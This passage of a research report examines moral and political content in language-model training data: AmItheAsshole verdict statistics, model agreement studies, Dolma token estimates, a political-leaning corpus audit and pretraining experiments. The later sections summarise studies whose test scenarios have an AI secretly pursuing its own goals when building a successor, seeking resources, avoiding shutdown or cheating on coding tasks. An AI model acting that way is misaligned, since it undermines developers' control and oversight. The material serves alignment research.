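| Doing something that a friend, partner or relative objects to | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Overreacting | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Not doing what a friend, partner or relative expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Causing harm or offence by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Having a feeling that may be wrong to have | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Being judgmental | 8.7% | 42.7% |

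Commenters assigned blame most often for cheating (45.3%) and deliberate dishonesty (43.2%), and less often for intentional harm (39.2%). This may be only because the forum gets posts about serious lies but not serious violence. Quarrels about chores and rent fall under a type of unfairness that includes not doing one's share. In a separate grouping by situation, the largest groups were family (21% of posts), the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%).

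Some moral questions hardly appear on the forum. Nguyen and colleagues found no topic for medical dilemmas, such as which patient should get a kidney, presumably because few people face them. The forum is for non-violent conflicts, and people who know they have done something terrible have little reason to ask whether they were wrong. The question "Am I the asshole?" also concerns one person's behaviour, so it is poorly suited to the ethics of war, taxation or eating meat. Even a very large number of posts about personal quarrels could teach a model little about those subjects.

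The mix of conflicts on the forum seems broadly true to life, at least in the United States. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Types of dilemma that were common on the forum also tended to be common in these accounts, with a correlation of 0.73, but the ranking differed somewhat, and accidental harm was the most common type in the accounts.

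The same study gives reason for caution about tools based on moral foundations theory. The researchers scored the posts with the eMFD, the dictionary based on annotated news. Several types of dilemma, including deliberate dishonesty, betrayed secrets and violations of privacy, correlated below 0.1 with every foundation. Either the foundations don't cover these concerns well or the eMFD is bad at detecting them, which is plausible given its odd entries. Either way, a count based on the eMFD would miss a good deal of what people on the forum argue about.

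### Most posters are cleared, but not unanimously

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) is the earliest large dataset from the forum. It has 32,766 posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and 626,714 verdicts from the comments. In this and later studies, commenters side with the poster more often than not.

| Study | Posts from | What the percentages count | NTA | YTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
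| Lourie and colleagues | November 2018 to April 2019 | Individual verdicts | 54.4% | 29.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2018 | Final labels | 65.3% | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2019 | Final labels | 55.1% | – |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | October 2022 to March 2023 | Final labels | 76.4% | 17% |

The forum does seem to have become more lenient, unless many posts had disappeared before Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected them. They left out deleted posts, so their 76.4% could be too high if posters judged to be in the wrong tend to delete their posts. But they kept 10,826 of the 13,205 posts they started with, and even if none of the others had been NTA, the share would have been 63%, still above the 2019 figure.

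The forum's verdicts also seem to have become more likely to blame only one side. In *Scruples*, 15.8% of verdicts were ESH, NAH or INFO. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), NTA and YTA made up 98.6% of 684,360 replies from the second half of 2024. The teams may not have recognized the codes equally well, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Training data drawn from recent threads would contain few examples of anyone concluding that both sides had behaved reasonably.

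The leniency could have several causes. People may post mainly when they expect support, or tell the story in a way that favours them. People who worry about their conduct may also tend to behave well. The verdicts alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Commenters often disagree, which the single label hides. Lourie and colleagues imagined an ideal predictor that knows exactly how opinion divides on every story, and estimated how uncertain it would still be about what one random commenter will say. For a story on which a share *p*ᵢ of commenters give verdict *i*, that uncertainty is

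*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*₅ ln *p*₅).

*H* is 0 if everyone agrees and ln 5, or 1.61, if all five verdicts are equally popular. The estimated average was about 0.74, so the ideal predictor would be roughly as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely verdicts (e^0.74 ≈ 2.1). This average does not describe a typical post, because some posts get near-unanimous verdicts and others divide the forum. Half of the posts had eight verdicts or fewer, too few to measure the division on any one of them well.

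A thread in which people argue over a verdict contains at least as much moral reasoning as one in which everybody writes "NTA" ("not the asshole"), so disagreement isn't a problem for counting moral content. But a dataset that keeps only the final label discards the arguments.

### One person's side of the story

Every post is one party's unchecked account, and some are surely invented. Commenters still give real verdicts on invented stories, so these posts are good evidence of what commenters think is wrong. They are worse evidence of which conflicts are common, because people who invent stories presumably choose ones that will attract attention. The match with the 510 Americans suggests that this distortion is limited, although that comparison was between types of dilemma and would not reveal exaggerated details.

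The people who post and vote are also unrepresentative of humanity as a whole. Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure of 44% for the share of Reddit users aged 18 to 29, and Kostiuk and colleagues note that users from the United States typically dominate its forums. Age and culture could matter a great deal for the least-blamed type of dilemma, not doing what a friend, partner or relative expects. Older people, or people in countries where adult children have stronger duties to their parents, might well be less forgiving.

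Moderators and researchers remove much of what people post. When Lourie and colleagues checked 625 posts by hand, 56.2% were unsuitable for their dataset, for instance because they had been deleted, were written by a moderator or were too short. Posters also edit their stories in reply to comments. The researchers recovered each original text from a copy that a program on the forum saves, so that edits wouldn't reveal the verdict. A corpus built from later copies may contain the edited versions, in which the poster has apologized or added a fact that could change the verdict.

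Filtering can even reverse the balance of verdicts, which across the whole forum favors NTA. Russo and colleagues wanted dilemmas that language models would not recognize from training. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, retell 22,451 posts in neutral terms, then asked it three times whether each retelling still resembled the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. Of the verdicts on those posts, 63% were YTA and 27% NTA. Nothing in the procedure mentioned blame, so posts whose writers were judged at fault were apparently harder to recognize as forum posts.

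### Do models agree with the forum?

If models learned their moral judgments largely from such threads, we might expect their verdicts to match. Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked seven models for a verdict and a reason on each of their 10,826 posts. They chose posts that, as far as they could tell, were newer than the models' training data. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

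GPT-4 agreed with the forum more than any other model did, with an alpha of 0.34. Given how often GPT-4 and the forum each used each verdict, that alpha implies they agreed on roughly 73% of posts. A program that always answered NTA would have agreed with the forum on 76%. Unlike that program, though, GPT-4 picked up some of the differences between stories.

The other models varied widely. Llama 2's verdict blamed the poster in 79.2% of cases, while Mistral's model hardly ever gave either of the two common verdicts and mostly gave those that blame everyone or no one. All seven models were presumably trained on a great deal of web text, so the differences are probably due more to the models' size and later training than to how many moral arguments were in their pretraining data. The models did better as a group. The more of them gave the verdict NTA for a post, the larger the share of commenters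 who had given it too.

Newer models' verdicts also depend on how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from early 2025 and on altered versions of them. Trivial changes, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again did. Retelling the same conflict in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. The narrator's perspective may influence the models, but the retellings also removed the signs that a story came from r/AmItheAsshole. A model that has learned that posters there are usually judged not at fault might change its verdict just because those signs are missing.

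In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) changed only the sex of the people involved in 11,270 posts on which at least 70% of commenters had agreed. This altered between 5% and 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. When the other party was a woman rather than a man, the odds that a model would blame the poster were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high. The experiment does not show where the models got this tendency. Commenters may have it too, but they saw only one version of each story.

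Models' explanations contain less varied reasons than the forum's. Russo and colleagues extracted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations and sorted them into 60 categories. The ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of mentions by models but only 35.2% of mentions by people. Models matched the split of opinion among commenters fairly well when nearly everyone agreed, but much less well when opinion was divided. So even if a corpus contains a wide range of moral reasons, the finished model may use only a few of them by default.

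### How much of the forum reaches a corpus

Few developers say how much Reddit text they use. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its open corpus Dolma, which includes Reddit posts and comments from December 2005 to March 2023. In the *Dolma* paper, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) put the Reddit portion at 89 billion of 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9%. Elsewhere in the paper they give 80 billion, which would be 2.6%.

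They do not say how much of this comes from r/AmItheAsshole, but a rough estimate is possible from the following assumptions.

- Dolma has about 370,000 of the forum's posts, the number that Yudkin and colleagues analysed.
- Each post has 400 words, close to the averages that Nguyen and colleagues report.
- Each post drew 125 comments, the ratio in the same researchers' unfiltered data. That makes 46 million comments.
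- One comment in ten, or 4.6 million, survived Dolma's filters. This is a guess.
- Each surviving comment has 190 words, the average for all Reddit documents in Dolma.
- Each word is 1.24 tokens, the ratio for Dolma's Reddit text.

The total is then

(370,000 × 400 + 4,600,000 × 190) × 1.24 ≈ 1.3 billion tokens,

which is about 1.4% of Dolma's Reddit text and 0.04% of the whole corpus. The next table shows how far the result moves under other assumptions about the number of posts and the share of comments kept.

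| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 185,000 | 370,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Comments before filtering | 23 million | 46 million | 125 million |
| Share of comments kept | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Tokens from the forum | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Share of Dolma | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

All three estimates assume that Dolma's list of 26,123 excluded forums, most of them banned or sexual, does not include r/AmItheAsshole. They include all of the forum's text, even background details such as seating plans and rides to the airport.

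At the middle estimate of 0.04% of the corpus, the forum's text covers hundreds of thousands of separate conflicts and would take someone nearly eight years to read, day and night. But if 4% of the corpus were moral text, roughly the rate in recorded speech, the forum would supply only about one hundredth of it. The claim that pretraining text is dense with human values therefore can't rest on judgment forums. If the claim is true, most of the evidence must be spread across ordinary pages.

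Other corpora may contain more or less. Common Crawl can pick up Reddit threads as ordinary web pages, along with news sites and blogs that repeat the best stories. The estimate includes none of this. Wettig and colleagues' figure of 8.3% for comment sections is a poor guide to how much there is, because it also covers arguments that have nothing to do with people's conduct, such as those about graphics cards. C4 probably has very little from the forum, since its blocklist of obscenities presumably removes any page that spells out "asshole".

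Access to Reddit's data has also changed since Dolma's cutoff. Reddit restricted automated access in April 2023, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen mention, and in 2024 it told most web crawlers to stay away and signed agreements giving Google and OpenAI access to its content. Makers of open corpora may therefore have to rely on older copies. Companies with a licence can train on recent threads, but how much they use is not public.

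### Stories without verdicts

A token count also doesn't show whether the story, the verdict and the reason stay together. In Dolma they don't, because it stores every Reddit post and comment as a separate document. Soldaini and colleagues chose this format because small models trained on it did better on the benchmarks than models trained on whole threads or on comments joined into dialogues.

A model trained on Dolma will therefore see the story about the sister and the pill separately from the verdict on it, if the comment containing the verdict survives. The model can still learn what people worry about and what reasons they give, and many comments restate enough of the story to make sense alone. But it loses training on how to get from a situation to a judgment.

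Dolma would probably exclude the sister's verdict, even though it was the forum's official answer, because the comment has about 300 characters and Dolma leaves out comments of fewer than 500. The post is long enough to be kept. The filter favours long explanations, which may be the most useful comments for learning moral reasons, but it removes short verdicts no matter how many people endorsed them.

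Dolma also drops comments with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below three. Soldaini and colleagues did this partly because low-scoring comments are more likely to provoke angry exchanges. On a judgment forum, a low score can just mean that the commenter took the unpopular side. If most voters in a thread favour the poster, careful comments judging against the poster (YTA) are the most likely to be dropped, and the remaining comments will look more unanimous than the discussion was.

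Keeping threads whole would avoid the separation, and a lower length limit would save more verdicts. The benchmarks that led the researchers to split the threads mostly test science questions, reading and common sense. None of them tests moral judgment, so they could not have shown whether splitting harms it.

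## A sampled audit of political content in training data

The estimate for r/AmItheAsshole depended on guesses about how much of the forum reached Dolma. Anyone with access to a finished corpus can avoid such guesses by classifying a random sample of its documents. Researchers have begun to study political content in finished corpora. *From Data to Model in Bias* is a statistical analysis of political bias in C4. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled four pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets and counted the documents that lean left or right. Political leaning is a different property from moral content, though arguments about welfare or minority rights are partly about what people owe one another.

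### Drawing the sample

Ceron and colleagues chose models with published training corpora that don't overlap. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained mainly on Dolma 3, then on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered mix. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl, and Pythia on a deduplicated version of EleutherAI's corpus, the Pile.

The researchers used reservoir sampling to draw a random sample from files of up to four terabytes. A program reads the corpus once and fills a "reservoir" with the first *N* documents. It then adds each later document with probability *N*/*i*, where *i* is the document's position in the sequence. Each document it adds replaces a random one in the reservoir.

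This gives every document the same chance of ending up in the sample. Document *i* enters with probability *N*/*i*. When document *j* arrives later, the chance that it displaces document *i* is *N*/*j* × 1/*N*, or 1/*j*, so document *i* survives that step with probability (*j* − 1)/*j*. In a corpus of *M* documents, multiplying the survival probabilities for all the steps after *i* gives *i*/*M*. The overall probability is therefore

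*N*/*i* × *i*/*M* = *N*/*M*,

which doesn't depend on *i*. The program never needs to know *M* in advance or to store more than *N* documents. Taking the first *N* documents would be simpler but risky, because a corpus may be stored source by source.

Ceron and colleagues sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora. They left out subsets devoted to code or mathematics, then removed documents that a language classifier did not recognize as English. This left between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents per corpus.

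The percentages are shares of English documents outside the code and mathematics subsets. If the excluded material made up 30% of a corpus's documents and none of it leaned left or right, a reported share of 6% would be 4.2% of all its documents. Each document counts once, whether it is a short comment or a book.

### Two models as classifiers

The classifier labels each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covers both apolitical text, such as recipes, and politically balanced text, such as centrist editorials, because Ceron and colleagues found it too hard to distinguish them consistently.

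Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, label each document. If one labels it neutral and the other labels it left- or right-leaning, the audit uses the leaning label. If they give opposite leanings, the audit uses Gemma's label. This rule finds more leaning documents than Gemma alone, but also makes more mistakes. On news articles, Gemma alone found 50% of the left-leaning ones with a precision of 0.87, while the pair found 59% with a precision of 0.83.

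The news articles came from 94 popular American outlets, and people had labelled each article individually. For a second test, Ceron and colleagues took 200 documents from Dolma. Two annotators marked whether each document supported or opposed eight policies, such as restricting migration, and the researchers converted these marks into left or right labels.

| Test set | Label | Documents | Precision | Recall |
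|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Left | 1,148 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| News articles | Neutral | 1,148 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| News articles | Right | 627 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Dolma documents | Left | 81 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Dolma documents | Right | 64 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The results on Dolma look better, but that test was easier. Ceron and colleagues picked the 200 documents because their wording resembled statements about the eight policies, and they checked political leaning on only the 145 that took a side. Because this check included no neutral documents, the only possible false positives were documents from the opposite side. The check therefore can't measure how often the classifier mislabels neutral documents, such as product reviews, as political. That error rate matters most in a corpus where about 19 in 20 documents are neutral.

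### How much of each corpus leans

| Dataset | Documents | Left | Right | Left or right | Left ÷ right (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 6.0% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 4.9% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 4.5% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 6.2% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
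| Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 2.6% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 2.3% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

On average, 5.4% of the documents from the four pretraining corpora lean left or right, compared with about 2.5% in the two post-training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by the widest margin in post-training data.

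Some of that margin may come from text that many people would not call political. One of the most common topics among politically leaning documents in the fine-tuning examples has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respectful". These presumably come from replies in which an assistant declines to generalize about a group of people. In an audit of moral content, such replies would probably fall under fairness, regardless of their political leaning.

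According to the *Olmo 3* report (2025), the model's developers sorted Dolma 3's web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then used the resulting 480 groups to rebalance the mix. The political share of the original crawl may therefore differ from 6.0%.

### What the intervals leave out

Ceron and colleagues calculated the intervals by redrawing each sample 10,000 times from its own documents. This measures the uncertainty from random sampling, which is small with samples this large. For Dolma 3, it is about 0.06 percentage points for the left-leaning share.

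The classifier's errors matter far more, and Ceron and colleagues did not correct the shares for them. The classifier wrongly flagged 14% of neutral news articles. Its false-positive rate on Dolma 3 must be lower, because it flagged only 6.0% of all documents there, and most web pages are presumably easier to recognize as neutral than an article about Congress. But even a much lower rate would change the shares substantially. The table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to Dolma 3, assuming that the classifier catches 80% of leaning documents.

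| Neutral documents wrongly flagged | Corrected leaning share of Dolma 3 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 4% | 2.6% |
| 6% | about 0% |

The ratio of left to right is uncertain too. The classifier misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones on both test sets, so the true imbalance could be larger than reported. False positives could instead make the reported imbalance too large. In the extreme case, if the classifier wrongly labelled 2% of neutral documents as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, removing these errors would cut Dolma 3's left share to about 1.9%, below its right share.

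That case is unlikely, because a check that doesn't use the classifier shows an imbalance in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets whose leaning they could determine from the labelled articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb's documents and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. This gap also overstates the imbalance, since about 74% of the outlets on the list lean left. An earlier version of the study weighted the outlets to offset this, and left-leaning outlets still accounted for 62% of the weighted total. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the imbalance in RefinedWeb fairly well, but not its size.

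### A topic share and a stance share

RefinedWeb can be compared with the catalogues because Wettig and colleagues prepared their Common Crawl sample with its filtering rules. In their sample, 7.9% of tokens were on pages about politics, while in RefinedWeb itself, 4.5% of documents lean left or right. Newer web data may contain more politics. *Olmix* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists about 611 billion tokens of political web pages, or 9.8% of a training mix that weights each source by its size.

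The 7.9% and 4.5% figures use different units, since one counts tokens and the other counts documents. More importantly, documents with a political leaning are not a subset of pages about politics. The 7.9% therefore can't be split into 4.5 points of partisan content and a neutral remainder.

A report of an election result is about politics but takes no side. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents into topics, 658 fell into a group on government and elections. But the documents that the classifier flagged as politically leaning include many on Christianity, schools and farm animals. WebOrganizer would file a sermon against abortion under religion, and an attack on bank regulation under finance and business.

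Suppose, for simplicity, that politics makes up 7.9% of documents as well as tokens. If no other documents lean left or right, 57% of political documents would have to lean to account for the 4.5% of RefinedWeb documents that do. If 2% of the other documents lean, they contribute 1.8 of those 4.5 percentage points, and about a third of political documents would have to lean to supply the remaining 2.7. About two fifths of all leaning documents would then fall outside the politics topic.

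The topic share measures how much of the training text is about politics, and the stance share measures how many documents take a side. The two could differ even more for moral content, because so much moral judgment appears on pages that aren't about ethics.

### The correlation of 0.88

Ceron and colleagues also asked whether models take the same sides as their training data. For the data, they had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether leaning documents support or oppose each of the eight policies. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the score is

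(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

which runs from −1 (all oppose) to 1 (all support).

The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. Each model answered every statement 30 times for each combination of six wordings and 12 instructions, or 2,160 times in total. Averaging the answers by policy gave the model a score on the same scale.

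The reported correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.88. This is an average over seven pairs of a model and a dataset, and each pair has only eight data points, one for each policy. To find the 95% interval for a correlation *r* based on *n* points, statisticians convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert the results back. With *r* at 0.88 and *n* at 8, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Averaging seven pairs narrows it less than seven independent studies would, because five of the pairs involve Olmo 3 and all of them use the same eight policies. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation is not statistically significant.

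Even eight points may overstate the amount of evidence. The table shows the published RefinedWeb counts and the position that Ceron and colleagues class as left-wing.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score | Left-wing position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | Support |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | Support |
| More social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | Support |
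| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | Support |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | Oppose |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | Oppose |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | Oppose |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | Oppose |

RefinedWeb leans left on all eight policies. A model that took the left-wing position on every policy with equal strength would reflect none of the differences between policies in the data, yet its scores would correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91. A correlation of 0.88 may therefore reflect little more than a left lean in both the corpora and the models.

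The correlation also doesn't show that a model's scores come from the corpus it trained on, because the scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate with each other at 0.997. If a model's scores correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's, they must correlate at between 0.84 and 0.91 with the Pile's, whether or not the model trained on the Pile. Reporting each model's correlation with corpora it did not train on would show this.

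The score also measures the ratio of supporting to opposing documents, not how many there are. Two supporting documents and one opposing document give the same score as 2,000 and 1,000. Even a perfect correlation would therefore not show how much text on a subject a model needs before it adopts the prevailing view, and the argument about dense human values depends on that amount.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a correlation, which cannot show which documents, if any, gave a model its stances. Establishing a cause requires changing the training text and retraining the model. They found the pattern in most base models, which suggests that pretraining contributes, but other comparisons of models before and after post-training have produced conflicting results. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) attributes models' uneven treatment of parties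 to pretraining and finds that later instruction training hardly changes it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, tested seven pairs of models and traced geopolitical bias to post-training. Both could be right, since they studied different biases, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the training corpus as the default explanation.

### What a moral version would need

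Researchers could reuse the sampling method unchanged to audit moral content, but they would need new labels. Ceron and colleagues' "neutral" category covers both pages unrelated to politics and pages that discuss it without taking a side. A moral audit should separate the two, because an essay on whether a son must pay his mother's debts is norm-laden even if it reaches no verdict.

Coders would also have to label random pages from the corpus to measure how often the classifier flags pages wrongly. A random draw of 200 documents from Dolma 3 would include only about 12 flagged as politically leaning, which is presumably why Ceron and colleagues searched near policy topics instead.

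The cost would be modest. Ceron and colleagues paid their outside annotator 15 euros an hour, and the 200 documents took 22 hours. At that pace, 2,000 random pages would take one coder 220 hours and cost about 3,300 euros. Disagreement between annotators could be a bigger problem, since the two in the study had an average kappa of 0.66 and only 0.55 on liberal society, the policy closest to many moral disputes.

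Moral views also need more than two categories. Left and right are workable labels for many political texts, but moral texts can't be sorted into right and wrong in the same way, because nearly everyone who makes a moral judgment believes it is correct. It would be better to follow the approach used for the eight policies. Researchers could list disputed norms, such as whether adult children must support their parents or whether people may lie to spare someone's feelings, and count the documents on each side. They would need a long list to compare a corpus with a model. With 50 independent norms instead of eight policies, the interval around a correlation of 0.88 would narrow to between 0.80 and 0.93.

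They would also have to report the number of documents as well as the balance between the two sides, because an undisputed norm, such as not hitting strangers, would score close to 1 in any corpus, however few documents state it.

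## Experiments that change the amount of value-laden text

To test whether a correlation like the one Ceron and colleagues found is causal, researchers have to train models that differ only in how much of one kind of text is in their training data. This is expensive, and no one appears to have done it for ordinary moral writing, such as arguments about wills and weddings. The closest experiments vary the amount of text about how AI systems behave, or about why certain requests are harmful.

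### Four models with different reading about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about dangerous AI makes it more likely to choose dangerous actions. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. All four trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

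- The first model trained on unfiltered text.
- The second trained on text without the documents that a blocklist flagged as related to AI. Repeats of other documents took their place, so the total stayed the same.
- The third trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation behaves well.
- The fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus the same amount of synthetic text in which the AI behaves badly.

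The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, but probably much less of it was about AI. The list caught every document with a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", and every document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It would presumably flag a page about electrical transformers. The researchers accepted such mistakes because they wanted high recall. They tuned the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of hostile or misaligned AI while flagging less than a tenth of the data.

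The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety articles, podcasts and textbook chapters. Each question puts an AI in a situation with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The misaligned option always offers the AI something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown.

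Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, in forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The documents describe scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, both as a base model and after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

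| Training text | Matched questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |

Removing text about AI and adding examples of good conduct each made the base models choose misaligned actions less often, including on the held-out questions. The examples of bad conduct had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the held-out ones.

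Post-training narrowed the gaps but did not close them. It also unexpectedly reversed one comparison, so that the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help a model learn what later training is meant to discourage.

### Why 1% outweighed 9%

Removing about 50 billion tokens lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points, while adding 5.5 billion tokens lowered it by 36 points. That is about 0.3 points per billion tokens removed and 6.5 per billion added. The comparison is crude because effects may not grow in proportion to the amount of text, but that alone probably doesn't explain a more than twentyfold difference.

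One reason is that the synthetic text was more relevant. All of it was about decisions such as whether an AI should deceive someone, while most of the flagged text was not. The synthetic text was also consistent. An ordinary crawl contains hostile robots, helpful robots and papers on neural networks, but the AI in the added documents always behaved well, and the documents explained why it rejected the alternative. Filtering could only remove bad examples, which left the model with little idea of what an AI would do in a crisis.

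Another comparison supports the point about relevance. The researchers made 881 million tokens of fiction by rewriting out-of-copyright books, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. Adding this fiction during midtraining worked much worse than adding about 500 million tokens of the scenario-based documents. Much of a novel is scenery and plot, and a story about a loyal companion on a raft has little in common with a scenario in which an AI is tempted to sabotage its successor.

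The timing of the text also mattered. The researchers trained other models that saw the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic. The table gives results for the matched questions. On these, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 44.7% of the time before post-training and 34.9% after.

| Synthetic text | When the model saw it | Tokens | Base model | After post-training |
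|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | At the very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved AI | At the very end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

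In the base models, a tenth or less of the text had a larger effect when it came last than the full amount had when spread throughout training. After post-training, the examples of bad conduct lowered the rate if they were spread throughout training but raised it if they came late. Someone who knew only that a corpus contained 5.5 billion tokens of text about badly behaved AI could not have predicted even the direction of the final effect.

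The share of moral text in a corpus is, on its own, weak evidence of what a model learns. A corpus with 4% moral text could affect a model more than one with 8%, if the 4% is more consistent, closer to the situations the model will face, or used later in training.

### How far the result reaches

Some of the rates are hard to interpret because each question has only two options. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the base model that scored 51% after training on text about badly behaved AI may have no tendency to choose it. The late-trained models that scored 67% and 74% clearly choose it more often than chance.

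Guessing could also account for part of the benefit of filtering. If a model guesses on a share *g* of the questions and chooses the misaligned option on a share *q* of the rest, its misaligned rate is

0.5*g* + *q*(1 − *g*).

If the filtered model never guessed, *q* would be 0.31. An unfiltered model with the same *q* would score 45% if it guessed on about 72% of questions, but no amount of guessing could produce the 9%. Guessing on so many questions seems unlikely, though the unfiltered model favoured one answer position more strongly than the other models did, which suggests that the content of the options influenced it less.

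The synthetic text was also far more concentrated than typical web text. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents, or two million tokens, on each side. The middle estimate for r/AmItheAsshole in Dolma works out to about 3,500 tokens per conflict, though the forum covers more than a hundred times as many situations. Results on the held-out questions show that the effect did not depend on exact matches, but these were still the same kind of multiple-choice question about the same kind of AI dilemma, by the same writer.

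On less similar tests, the effect was weaker or absent. Adding the documents hardly changed the models' scores on a questionnaire about the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. The documents also did not protect the models when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, which made all four give extreme answers on unrelated subjects. Each main condition had only one training run, so the results don't show how much a second run with the same text would differ.

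OpenAI tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study.

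In conversations, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the documents about bad conduct helped more than those about good conduct. In tests where the models acted on their own, such as coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that either kind of document may simply make the subject more salient to the model. If so, the amount of discussion could matter more than whether it describes good or bad conduct, at least in conversation. However, this experiment used much less text than the original experiment and added it at only one stage.

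All of this evidence concerns text about AI. A test addressed to "an AI assistant" obviously favors text about AI assistants over text about ordinary people, such as landlords and sisters. The density claim, that pretraining text is rich in human values, is about text on ordinary people, and a model might learn from that text differently.

### Teaching a model why something is wrong

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added text that is closer to human morality, because it deals with wrongs people commit, such as fraud, harassment and hacking. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 before training models with 1.7 billion parameters on it. They had a language model rewrite text with middling ratings to explain the harm. For example, the model rewrote the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching as a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.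 In this report's terms, the rewriting turned a moral topic into explicit moral content.

The researchers used text with the two highest ratings to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then had a model turn these dialogues into articles with an explicit moral lesson, and they call these articles moral education data.

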